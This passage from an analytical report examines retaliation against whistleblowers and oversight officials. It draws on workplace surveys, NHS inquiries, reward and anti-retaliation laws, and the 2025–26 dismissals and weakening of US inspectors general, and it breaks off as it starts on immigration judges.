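The analysts and journalists who spoke up were also unusually secure beforehand. Half of the analysts already held a top ranking, compared with a tenth of their peers, and 10 of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers exposed appeared in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. Their good outcomes may be weak evidence of what would happen to a junior analyst who did the same.

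### Retaliation in ordinary workplaces

Surveys of employees used to show much less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, 22 percent of Americans who had reported misconduct at work said they had experienced retaliation, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012). IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012) put the figure at 12 percent in 2007. It warned that the survey measures perceived retaliation, which could include missing a promotion the employee would not have received anyway.

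More recent figures are far higher. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), which now runs the survey, questioned 2,845 employees of American companies in 2023. Of those who had reported misconduct, 49 percent perceived retaliation, according to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024).

| Survey year | American reporters who perceived retaliation |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 12% |
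| 2011 | 22% |
| 2013 | 22% |
| 2017 | 44% |
| 2020 | 66%, 71% or nearly 80% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 49% |

The figures for 2013 and 2017 come from ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). All three figures for 2020 also come from ECI. Its chief executive gave the highest in an interview with Corporate Compliance Insights (2021), ECI (2023) published the middle one, and the lowest is from the 2024 report, which covers only for-profit companies. ECI has also changed how it collects data as it moved between outside survey firms. Since its figures for a single year can differ by more than ten points, they are not a good guide to a trend, and much of the apparent fourfold rise since 2007 may come from differences in method.

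The recent level is more believable because a separate survey found the same one. In its 2024 survey, the British-based Institute of Business Ethics (IBE) reported that 49 percent of Americans who had spoken up about misconduct suffered some disadvantage or retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2021. The survey's global average was 46 percent. ECI's median across 42 countries in 2022 was also 46 percent, although national figures ranged from 30 percent in Brazil to 74 percent in India.

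### Why the figures differ

The gap between 82 and 49 percent is smaller than the old gap between 82 and 22, but 82 and 49 measure different things. Dyck and colleagues counted people who lost their jobs or much of their responsibility at work. In ECI's 2023 survey, the most common forms of retaliation were being ignored by coworkers or a supervisor, unwelcome assignments, verbal abuse from coworkers and exclusion from decisions. Coworkers are responsible for much of this, as the laboratory experiments on shunning suggest. If the surveys counted only lost jobs and responsibilities, their figure would be lower and the gap wider.

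The misconduct differs too. Half of the frauds that outsiders and employees exposed cost at least $34 million in fines and settlements, and all of them became news. Survey respondents may have told a supervisor about a theft or a breach of the company's internet policy. The people who report may not be very different, though. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) found that most of the factors that motivate people to report internally and externally are very similar, although the outcomes may differ.

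Surveys also miss some of those who suffer most. ECI's global survey was open only to people working at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, so it left out anyone who had lost a job for reporting and not found another. Dyck and colleagues' percentage leaves out the ten anonymous employees, who may have escaped punishment because nobody knew who they were. If all ten escaped it, about half of all 27 employees suffered for reporting. That is close to the survey figure, though the harm was usually more severe than what survey respondents described.

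Neither source includes witnesses who expected retaliation and stayed silent. In IBE's American survey, 43 percent of employees who didn't report misconduct said they were afraid of jeopardising their job, and 35 percent didn't believe anyone would act on a report. Suppose 100 employees witness misconduct. Sixty work in departments where 30 percent of reporters suffer retaliation, and 40 work where 80 percent do. If 50 people from the safer departments report and 10 from the others do, 38 percent of reporters suffer retaliation. If all 100 had reported, 50 percent would have suffered it.

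This kind of silence could also make retaliation appear to decline. ECI found that the share of witnesses who reported misconduct fell from 71 percent in 2020 to 64 percent in 2023, while the share of reporters who perceived retaliation fell from 66 to 49 percent. Out of every 100 witnesses in 2020, then, 71 reported and about 47 of those reporters perceived retaliation. If the seven who dropped out by 2023 had all come from those 47, 40 of the remaining 64 reporters, or 62 percent, would still have perceived it. So fear of reporting can explain only a small part of the decline, unless many other witnesses started reporting at the same time. The rest came from better treatment, different respondents or milder cases.

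### Punishment without dismissal in the National Health Service

Employers can punish whistleblowers without firing them, as cases from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) show. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, senior doctors reported an unusual number of deaths among newborn babies. They suspected a nurse, Lucy Letby, whom courts later convicted of murdering and attempting to murder infants there. Ercole recounts that executives ordered the doctors into mediation with Letby and made them apologise to her in writing. This treated a report about patient safety as a quarrel between colleagues. A later manager could also easily read the apology as an admission that the doctors had been wrong.

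A public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall examined what happened at the hospital from 2015 to 2018. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, published in September 2026, found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit despite the doctors' repeated concerns. Earlier action could have saved some of the babies from death or harm, according to *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026). The inquiry found that the chief executive, medical director and nursing director were unwilling to take the doctors seriously and acted to protect the hospital's reputation (Ham, *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, 2026). The inquiry also criticised all three for obstructing a police investigation. The government apologised to the families on the day of publication, in the Department of Health and Social Care's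 *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026).

Directors conspired against a different chief executive of the same hospital in a plan they called "Project Countess". They offered a settlement that combined a threat with a payment, much as the pressure groups do in the model of Dal Bó and colleagues. If a whistleblower accepts such a settlement, it may leave no public trace. This one became known because the dispute reached a tribunal.

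In 2023, an independent review described a climate of fear at University Hospitals Birmingham, where a junior doctor had died by suicide and left a note blaming the organisation's culture. Colleagues as well as managers punished people who raised concerns by labelling them difficult or clinically weak, which damaged their reputations. Being labelled clinically weak is especially damaging to an overseer because it gives others a reason to disbelieve the next report. The label is also hard to disprove, since some doctors who raise concerns really are weak clinicians.

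Hospitals can also refer a doctor or nurse who reports a problem to the professional regulator, which can end their career. By 2015, retaliatory referrals were common enough to prompt the regulator to commission a review. The employer can present such a referral as a duty to patients, and in some cases it will be one. Long litigation also puts whistleblowers at a disadvantage, because a hospital can usually afford lawyers for longer than an employee can.

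These inquiries all followed a disaster or a scandal, so they can't show how many NHS hospitals treat whistleblowers well. Ercole cites similar findings from inquiries over three decades as evidence that legal protection, including the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, has brought no stable improvement. But even if most hospitals had improved a great deal, there would still be inquiries into those that had not.

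### Rewards for reporting

The US False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against Civil War profiteers, now lets a person who exposes fraud against the federal government keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money the government recovers. Three employees' cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample had already produced rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though suits under the Act took five to ten years and many end without a reward.

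The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees in that industry are much more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14 percent of the frauds in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But the percentages imply that only about 17 of the 152 frauds were in healthcare, and that employees exposed about seven of them. If they had exposed three fewer, the rate would have been 24 percent. Healthcare workers may also differ from other employees in ways that are hard to measure, such as a stronger sense of duty to patients.

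Critics of rewards usually object that they attract weak or invented claims. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting frivolous suits, defined as those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, and found proportionally fewer of them in healthcare than elsewhere. This is some evidence against the objection, but shareholders brought these suits, and a baseless claim by an employee that never became public would not have led to one.

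The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended rewards to people who report violations of securities law to the SEC. These whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. According to Chicago Booth, a former surgeon in Brazil received $4.5 million for reporting a kickback scheme at the medical-device company Zimmer Biomet.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied whether these rewards prevented fraud. Nobody can count undetected frauds, so they relied on the F-score, which uses figures such as a company's accruals, performance and outside financing to estimate how likely its accounts are to contain a misstatement. For comparison, they needed companies that the new law would affect less. Seventeen states had already passed laws rewarding people who exposed securities fraud by companies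 whose shares the states' pension funds held, so these companies had faced the threat of a paid whistleblower before 2010.

According to Chicago Booth's summary, Berger and Lee analysed more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. Companies exposed to a state law lowered their F-scores by 12 percent between 2008 and 2010. Those with no earlier exposure lowered theirs by up to 22 percent once the federal rewards began. Audit fees did not change significantly, so companies don't seem to have lowered their scores by buying much more auditing.

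A company's F-score can fall without any reduction in fraud, for instance because the company raises less money from outside investors, and the study began during a financial crisis. Comparing the two groups of companies deals with some of this, but it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, which also gave whistleblowers stronger rights to sue over retaliation.

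Over the program's first ten years, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips and paid $1.1 billion to 214 whistleblowers, or about one reward for every 240 tips. This ratio is weak evidence that rewards attract worthless claims, because an accurate tip can earn nothing if the penalty is below $1 million, another person reported first or the SEC lacked the staff to pursue it. Reading the tips still costs money, however. A Bloomberg investigation also found that the program often ignored its own rules, kept much of its work secret and enriched law firms that had hired former SEC officials.

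### Laws against retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies from dismissal for reporting fraud and required audit committees to accept anonymous complaints. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act brought more employees forward. Employees exposed 18 percent of the frauds they studied from before the act and 13 percent of those from afterwards.

However, a drop in the employees' share doesn't necessarily mean that they exposed fewer frauds, because the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period. Suppose that for every 100 frauds exposed before the act, employees had exposed 18 and auditors 6. If auditors then exposed 30 and everyone else exposed the same number as before, the total would be 124. The auditors' share would be 24 percent, and the employees' share would fall from 18 to 14.5 percent. The figures therefore give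 no evidence that the protections helped, but hardly any evidence that employees reported less either. The sample also ends in 2004, when the law was only two years old. Another study found 137 allegations of financial fraud among complaints that employees had made under the act's whistleblower provisions, so some employees were using them.

Dyck and colleagues suggest several reasons why protection might not help much. A law can preserve a whistleblower's current job without making coworkers friendlier or bringing the next promotion. It also does little if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud is known. The act changed more for auditors. It moved the power to hire them from managers to independent directors and gave them new duties to examine internal controls. Their legal risks had also grown after Enron. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell which of these changes mattered most.

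Companies' own rules have a stronger statistical link with retaliation. In the 2011 survey, according to CFA Institute, only 2 percent of reporters at companies with a comprehensive ethics programme perceived retaliation. A company that sets up a thorough programme probably treated its staff better in the first place, so the low rate is probably not due to the programme alone. ECI's 2024 report associates one element, disciplining the wrongdoer when an investigation confirms a report, with 34 percent less retaliation. Discipline may remove the person most likely to retaliate. It may also end the matter sooner, and ECI has found that employees who have to report to several places face more retaliation.

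### Who stays, who finds work and who keeps quiet

None of these rules necessarily keeps a strict overseer in the job. Rewards may even encourage overseers to leave, because an employee who receives $35 million has less reason to return to work. Rewards can raise the reporting rate while the people who report continue to leave.

Dyck and colleagues' accounts of whistleblowers' later careers are mostly bleak. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved between five towns over the next ten years. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, predicted that Bingham would never work in corporate America again. Many others reported having to change industry or move away to escape harassment. But these accounts cover 17 named people and come largely from the press, which is more likely to report on someone whose career was ruined than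 on someone who quietly found a good job elsewhere. ICG's chief executive did find a good job, but he had arrived after the trouble began and could leave with his reputation intact.

Some strict employees probably leave without ever reporting. Dyck and colleagues suggest that the best way for an employee to protect their reputation is to change jobs as soon as possible and say nothing. No survey counts these departures as retaliation, and they bring no fraud to light.

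Who remains also depends on what happens to people who were criticised or disciplined for their own conduct. After the deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital, the chief executive whom the inquiry criticised moved to another leadership role in the NHS. The inquiry has recommended barring managers dismissed for serious misconduct from such roles, but this would not cover those who leave before being dismissed. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for improper conduct in the audit of Waste Management.

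It is harder to establish whether colleagues report less after seeing a reporter punished. Between 2013 and 2017, perceived retaliation in ECI's surveys doubled, yet the share of witnesses who reported misconduct rose from 64 to 75 percent. By 2023 the share had fallen back to 64 percent, with reporting down for all 21 kinds of misconduct in the survey. Perceived retaliation was only slightly higher than in 2017. ECI notes that the two rates tend to rise and fall together. Employees who work on the road, for example at clients' sites, were the most likely to report misconduct in 2023 (78 percent) and to perceive retaliation for doing so (74 percent).

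A chilling effect should produce less reporting where retaliation is more common, which is the opposite of this pattern. The figures fit better with selection among witnesses. When only a few people report, they tend to be the ones with little to fear, and when more people report, managers or coworkers are more likely to punish the additional ones. This selection could hide a real chilling effect. Separating the two would require following the same employees before and after a colleague near them was punished, but ECI's surveys question different people each time.

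## The removal of United States inspectors general

A United States government employee who discovers fraud can take the evidence to their agency's inspector general, who runs an independent office inside the agency. The office's auditors examine whole programmes, and its investigators follow up allegations against particular employees, contractors and grant recipients. Unlike most whistleblowers, an inspector general has a legal duty to look for wrongdoing, staff to help find it and the power to demand documents.

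Congress set up this system with the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The act requires the offices to be independent and objective. Agency officials may not prevent an inspector general from starting or carrying out an investigation or issuing a subpoena, although the heads of a few departments, such as Homeland Security, can halt some sensitive work if they explain why to Congress. Presidents must choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation. Twice a year, each office reports the worst problems it has found, and the agency head must send the report to Congress unedited.

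These rules protect inspectors general from the heads of their agencies much more than from the president, who appoints the inspectors general of the largest agencies with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. The law gives these officials no fixed term and doesn't limit dismissal to cases of misconduct or poor work. Since 2008 the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal, and since 2022 the notice has had to include a substantive rationale with case-specific reasons.

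### Removals from 1981 to 2025

When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, he dismissed all the inspectors general he had inherited, then rehired some after members of Congress objected. No later president did anything similar until 2025. According to *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Pasternak, 2026), Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one inspector general, both for alleged cause. Donald Trump removed five in 2020. One of them, Michael Atkinson, said that Trump had fired him for properly handling a whistleblower's complaint. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress wrote the 2022 rule on giving reasons for removals in response to the 2020 firings.

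On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed inspectors general by email, 17 by most counts and as many as 19 by others. They included 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. The identical two-sentence emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Trump gave Congress no notice. Asked about the firings, he called them "a very common thing to do" and said of the inspectors general, "They're not my people."

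The January dismissals removed nearly everyone, so they were a poor way to single out strict inspectors general. They look more like a change of personnel than a punishment for particular reports, and nobody in the administration accused those dismissed of doing their jobs badly.

Several later removals came soon after unwelcome findings. On 10 February 2025 Paul Martin, inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had undermined the agency's checks on $8.2 billion of humanitarian aid. Trump fired Martin the next day. In May, René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told House committees that the department was withholding documents and staff from a review of its own job cuts. Trump replaced Rocque less than two weeks later. In November Trump fired Joe Allen, who oversaw the Federal Housing Finance Agency. According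 to press reports that Pasternak cites, Allen was about to tell Congress that the agency was refusing to cooperate.

Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Martin's dismissal is stronger evidence than most because Trump had spared him in the mass dismissal 18 days earlier. But the administration was dismantling USAID at the time and might have dismissed him anyway. By March 2026, Trump had fired at least 21 inspectors general since returning to office.

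### An unlawful dismissal without reinstatement

Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 sued to get their jobs back. In September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She still refused to reinstate them, because courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, which money can't make good later. Trump could have removed all eight lawfully by waiting 30 days, so in her view they had lost a month's work. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as writing that the "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

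Reyes did not decide whether Congress can impose the notice rule on a president or whether the eight could claim back pay. She paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related dispute over the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the president, overturning a 90-year-old decision that had let Congress shield members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

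The inspectors general's case then resumed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no appeal up to 20 July 2026. That day, Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could settle the remaining questions without a trial. By then the Senate had confirmed successors to several of the eight inspectors general.

The ruling doesn't seem to have deterred the president. In October 2025, a month after Reyes issued it, Trump fired Parisa Salehi, the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice to Congress or a stated reason.

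### Who took over

The January dismissals seem to have removed strict and lenient inspectors general alike, so any lasting composition effect depends mainly on the successors.

Six of the first eight inspectors general whom Trump appointed after January 2025 had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations, according to a count by Government Executive that Pasternak cites. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs until July 2025 and became the department's inspector general in August. Christopher Fox, who oversees the intelligence agencies, had advised the director of national intelligence. John Walk advised the secretary of agriculture before becoming the department's inspector general. The Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman.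 Pasternak found only one earlier exception, in 1981, to a four-decade practice of avoiding such conflicts.

The next group of inspectors general may be similar. By November 2026 the White House had sent the Senate six more nominees. Three committees took them up in a single week, before Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. The nominee for the Interior Department, Dennis Kirk, co-wrote a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. In *Project 2025 contributor nominated for government watchdog position*, Newhouse (2026) reported in August that Kirk was already working in the inspector general's office as a political appointee. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), the office declined to say who had placed Kirk there or whether it had kept him away from open investigations.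 At his hearing, Kirk promised independent oversight.

Some inspectors general with political backgrounds may turn out to be strict, and a former adviser knows where a department's problems are. Career officials can also be accommodating. Brian Harrison, a career government employee whom Trump made acting inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), told staff that Congress had meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

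When Trump took office, 32 percent of the inspector general positions that require Senate confirmation were vacant. The share was over 75 percent in October 2025 and still over 70 percent when Piper examined the 2027 budget proposal in *Weakening the watchdogs*. Temporary heads therefore ran more of these offices than Trump's confirmed appointees did.

### The administration's case

The administration argues that inspectors general exercise the president's power, so the president must be free to choose who exercises it. In court, the Justice Department argued that Congress can't attach preconditions to their removal, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Soskin (2025), a former Transportation Department inspector general, agreed in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that removal at will is the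 overwhelming default under the Constitution and that the narrow exceptions don't cover these officials. The Supreme Court's decision of June 2026 strengthened this argument.

There is also a practical argument. Harrison told HUD staff that independence was supposed to reduce friction between an inspector general and a secretary but had come to increase it. An inspector general whom the secretary trusts might get documents sooner and persuade managers to act on more recommendations. A large part of the job is finding fraud by contractors and benefit claimants, a goal the president and the inspectors general share. Several of the new appointees have joined the administration's "war on fraud". White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers described the nominees as highly qualified and said Trump was restoring integrity and transparency that earlier administrations had neglected.

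This argument works for fraud against the government, but much less well when the secretary's own decisions are the problem. In August 2026, more than a year after Trump replaced Rocque at the Education Department, the office complained in another report that the department had refused to hand over an organisation chart, so the change of leadership didn't bring the office better access. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, kept his job in January 2025, but in March 2026 he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office and had revoked or denied its access to at least eight databases. One refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

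### Fewer reports from smaller offices

The Partnership for Public Service counted the reports that inspectors general in Cabinet departments issued between October 2025 and March 2026, the first half of the government's 2026 fiscal year. On average, the offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than they had in 2020–24. Eleven offices issued fewer audit reports and two issued more. Audit reports fell most at the Education Department, by 66 percent. Eight of the 11 offices with figures for investigative reports issued fewer of them.

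The decline could mean that the offices had become more lenient, but the average office also had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024. Dividing the number of reports by the number of staff gives a rough idea of how much of the decline the staff losses explain.

| Office | Staff | Investigative reports | Investigative reports per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% | −7% |
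| Treasury | −31% | −55% | −35% |
| Education | −28% | −54% | −36% |
| HUD | −25% | −59% | −45% |

By the same calculation, audit reports per employee rose by about 5 percent. But the staff figures are for May, and some of the employees who had left by then were still at work when their offices wrote the reports. Piper put the average loss at 10 percent after the administration's first year, which is closer to the middle of the period. With that figure, audits per employee fell by about 6 percent and investigations by about 17 percent. Staff cuts would then explain around two thirds of the fall in audits but less than half of the fall in investigations.

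The three offices in the table that lost the most staff produced far fewer investigations per remaining employee. The Partnership for Public Service offers an innocent explanation for part of this. The law requires certain audits but mostly leaves investigations to the inspector general's judgement, so a short-handed office will cut investigations first. An office whose leaders or staff want to avoid trouble would also cut them first, because investigations involve accusations against particular people. The counts can't distinguish these explanations.

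A government shutdown further complicates the comparison. It lasted 43 days in October and November 2025, or 24 percent of the half-year. If every office had stopped work for all 43 days and had 10 percent fewer staff throughout the half-year, output would have fallen by about 32 percent, more than the actual fall in audits or investigations. This is an upper limit, because some staff probably worked through the shutdown and offices may have caught up afterwards. Still, the shutdown and staff losses could explain the averages without any loss of strictness. The Partnership for Public Service revised its analysis to allow for the shutdown's effect on when offices released their twice-yearly reports to Congress, which is separate from how many audits they completed.

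The shutdown affected the whole government, so it doesn't easily explain why two departments issued more audits than before while Education issued a third of its usual number. Counts for April to September 2026 would help, because if the shutdown mainly delayed reports, the offices should have issued many of them in that period.

The 2020–24 baseline includes the pandemic, when Congress gave inspectors general extra money to examine relief spending, so some decline was likely under any president.

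Report counts also do not measure content. A review of a single clinic counts as much as a review of a national programme, and a report still counts as one even if somebody has deleted its most embarrassing section. The Partnership for Public Service says there is little reason to think the offices are writing fewer but more ambitious reports, but it does not test whether their reports have become milder. Such a change is harder to measure than a change in immigration judges' decisions, because the judges rule on many thousands of broadly similar cases, while inspectors general choose most of what they examine.

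Staff cuts may also be partly retaliatory. Congress had not reduced the offices' funding on average since 2024, but the administration shrank their staffs through early retirement, unfilled vacancies and some dismissals. Its 2027 budget proposed cuts of 28 percent for the Interior and Justice offices, compared with 6 percent for Defense and 2 percent for Health and Human Services. Piper points out that recently confirmed Trump appointees led the Defense and Health and Human Services offices. The pattern is loose, since the State Department's office had no such appointee and faced a cut of only 4 percent. Cuts made to punish past reports would reduce the share of violations that overseers notice, even if every remaining auditor were as strict as before.

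### Deleted sections and frightened staff

The best evidence on what the offices now leave out comes from their own staff. NOTUS's August 2026 investigation, *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, draws on interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous, and on draft reports and a recording.

The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, used to publish preliminary alerts when it found something especially worrying. Two people told NOTUS that Secretary Doug Collins's office complained that these alerts distracted senior staff, and that Mason stopped them. Mason confirmed the change and called the alerts burdensome and ineffective.

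Draft reports show that Mason also removed whole sections about how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. She told employees that the subject was outside the report's scope, but they said that VA staff had raised the problem during the investigation and that the passages belonged in the report. Mason also limited coverage of staff shortages in reports. She told NOTUS that her office was waiting for a clearer account of the department's workforce goals, and that medical staff who complained of shortages were giving their "perception", which amounted to "hearsay".

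The office used to give congressional committees a week's notice of a report and offer to brief them on any that wasn't routine. Mason now briefs them only as a report comes out, and only if they ask. One employee said she also wanted to know whether staff could take concerns to the department's leaders without writing about them publicly. Mason says her office has kept its independence. She told NOTUS that she passes Collins's concerns on to staff but makes the final decisions herself.

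Mason confirmed several of the changes, including some that suited the department she had recently worked for, so those changes are firmer evidence than anonymous accounts of motive. An editor can still have good reasons to cut a passage, and Mason may sincerely believe that the cut passages were poor evidence.

The VA employees found the shortage of doctors, wrote it down and argued for keeping it in the report. They were no less strict than before, but the public saw less of what they found. The office has about 990 employees, and replacing one of them changed what it published. Composition effects can therefore be very large when one person approves all the reports, even if few others leave.

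Elsewhere, the new heads have moved or dismissed their own investigators. D'Esposito fired the career official who ran investigations at the Labor Department's office almost as soon as he arrived, two people told NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into an alleged inappropriate relationship between Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who has since stepped down, and a member of her staff. The office had not published its findings by August, and it didn't respond to questions. D'Esposito has also appeared at a campaign event with Trump and urged the audience to vote for every Republican they could find.

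At the Education Department's Office of Inspector General, Terry Harris went from a senior post in investigations to one running technology services, and lost her law enforcement status. A colleague said the move had made agents worry about doing anything that would draw attention to them. The office declined to comment. It may have had an ordinary reason for the transfer, but the worry the colleague described doesn't depend on what the reason was.

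A chilling effect would begin this way, and other staff described one directly. A senior official in one office said that acting heads from the career staff were "scared to death to do anything". Another senior official said people feared the consequences of writing anything their inspector general didn't want to publish. An employee at the VA office said that anyone who gives Mason feedback gets a reputation as "a resister" and loses influence. Martin, who had been inspector general at NASA before USAID, said that self-censorship and the firings had reduced scrutiny of no-bid contracts and of abuses by managers.

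These accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, so they can't show how common self-censorship is. Self-censorship is also harder for reporters to document than deletion, because deleted passages survive in drafts, while a passage an auditor decides not to write leaves no record.

Some of the same caution has appeared at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, even though the January dismissals did not affect it. One GAO employee told NOTUS that colleagues now spend extra time on the tone of reports because they are nervous about the administration's reaction. They also decided against starting a couple of projects in 2025 because they expected agencies not to cooperate. Replacing an inspector general can't explain the change of tone, which suggests that fear can spread to overseers the president hasn't removed,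 although one employee's account is thin evidence for an agency of that size.

### Acting heads who want the permanent job

Older evidence on offices without a permanent head is less worrying. In 2018 GAO surveyed inspectors general, acting inspectors general and their staff. Respondents thought that having an acting head had little effect on an office's work, but that acting heads appeared less independent than permanent ones.

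The temporary heads in that survey had usually taken over after an ordinary departure. Those who took over in 2025 had just seen the president dismiss their bosses, and some of them have since lost the acting post. The survey also asked people to judge their own offices, and overseers who have become more cautious may not notice the change. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that a vacancy by itself does much harm.

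Permanent appointees don't necessarily run better offices, either. A 2016 case study of inspectors general by John Hudak and Grace Wallack of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, describes political appointees in its title as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness. Legally, any inspector general whom a president nominates is a political appointee, including those whom Trump dismissed. Efficiency is also different from strictness, since an office could look very efficient by recovering a great deal of money from dishonest contractors while never criticising a secretary.

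A more specific danger is that an acting inspector general may want the permanent post. Charles Edwards, acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security from 2011 to 2013, hoped to get the job permanently. A Senate inquiry found that he had altered and delayed reports to suit senior officials in the department. The administration could give him the job he wanted, and that was enough to make him less independent even though no one had threatened to dismiss him.

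Edwards is a single case, which came to light because staff complained. But it fits what insiders told the Project On Government Oversight about temporary heads who avoid controversial projects. A survey of whether an office is still doing its work could easily miss both problems.

### What the legal safeguards have achieved

The rule requiring notice and reasons has done little for the people it was meant to protect. Trump ignored it in January 2025, and the inspectors general stayed dismissed even after Judge Reyes ruled that he had broken it. Reyes's reasoning also suggests that the rule is weak even when a president obeys it, because a president can lawfully remove an inspector general after a month's notice, so a court enforcing the rule can restore the job only for that month. The rule might still discourage some removals by forcing a president to explain them. A later award of back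 pay would add a financial cost to breaking it, though the Treasury would pay rather than the president.

The heads of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, can be removed only with the approval of a separate advisory board. Officials at the parent agency tried to fire its director, Michael Abramowitz, without that approval. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an order that prevents them from doing so, in an opinion by Pillard (2026), *Abramowitz v. Lake*. The judges found the approval requirement consistent with the president's constitutional powers. Abramowitz is not an inspector general, and agency officials rather than the president tried to remove him. But the approval requirement gave him an enforceable right to stay, which a rule requiring only advance notice did not give inspectors general. This protection depends on the board's independence, and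 a president who can replace the board may eventually get its approval.

Requiring the president to show cause for a removal, such as misconduct or neglect, would protect inspectors general more than requiring notice does. Congress has never imposed this requirement for inspectors general whom the president appoints, so it is untested. The Supreme Court's decision in June 2026 makes it doubtful that Congress could. Writers at Lawfare argue that Congress can still protect "inferior" officers, who answer to a superior with the power to override their decisions. Inspectors general fit this description only partly, because by law they work under the general supervision of an agency head who usually can't stop their investigations. This independence makes them useful as overseers, but it also weakens the argument that Congress can protect their jobs.

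Fixed terms would at least remove uncertainty about when an inspector general has to leave. The Postal Service's inspector general serves for seven years and can be removed only for cause, but the Postal Service's governors make that appointment. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. That protection lasted until the most recent term ended in December 2025, when the choice of a successor fell to Trump, the head of the government that GAO audits. He nominated Eric Ueland. As with rotating auditors, a term limit doesn't help much with the choice of the next person. The fixed term also didn't stop agencies from refusing to cooperate with GAO while it lasted.

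Congress has also tried to limit acting heads. The Vacancies Act caps how long someone can fill a post temporarily, but the Education Department case shows how easily an administration can work around the cap. Mark Priebe, a senior official in the department's inspector general's office, became its acting head in late 2025. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO later found that the legal period for an acting head had ended on 19 November and that Priebe had used the title unlawfully from December to April. He then ran the office without the title for about a month. On 11 May 2026 the White House nominated Heidi Semann for the permanent post. The nomination made it lawful to have an acting head again, and Priebe took the title back the next day.

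GAO published its finding in September, five months after the violation had ended. GAO can report a breach of the Vacancies Act but can't remove anyone. Trump withdrew Semann's nomination the day GAO published the finding. Eleven days later he nominated Priebe, who left the department the same day.

The Vacancies Act generally stops people from serving as acting head of an office once the president has nominated them to lead it permanently. This deals with part of the problem that Edwards illustrated, but acting heads who hope to be nominated have the most reason to please the president in the months before a nomination, when the restriction doesn't apply. Priebe may not have been counting on a nomination, since he applied in August to become Rhode Island's inspector general. Making acting heads ineligible for the permanent post would remove the incentive to please the president, but it would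 also rule out some of the people who know the office best.

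## Immigration judges: who was removed, and how the rest decide

An American immigration judge decides whether the government may deport a person. The government's lawyers argue for deportation, and the judge can rule against them, often by granting asylum to someone with a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. Despite their title, these judges are Justice Department employees. The attorney general hires and supervises them, and has dismissed many of them since 2025.

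Immigration judges rule only on the cases in front of them, whereas inspectors general look for wrongdoing. Each judge decides hundreds of broadly similar cases, and the department publishes the outcomes, so researchers can see how the dismissed judges had ruled, how their replacements rule and whether the judges who stayed now rule differently.

A grant of asylum is the nearest equivalent to reporting a violation, because the judge has found that the government should not deport the applicant. The grant rate is only a rough measure of how strict judges are with the government, because it can fall when judges become more compliant, when applicants have weaker claims, or when the law narrows.

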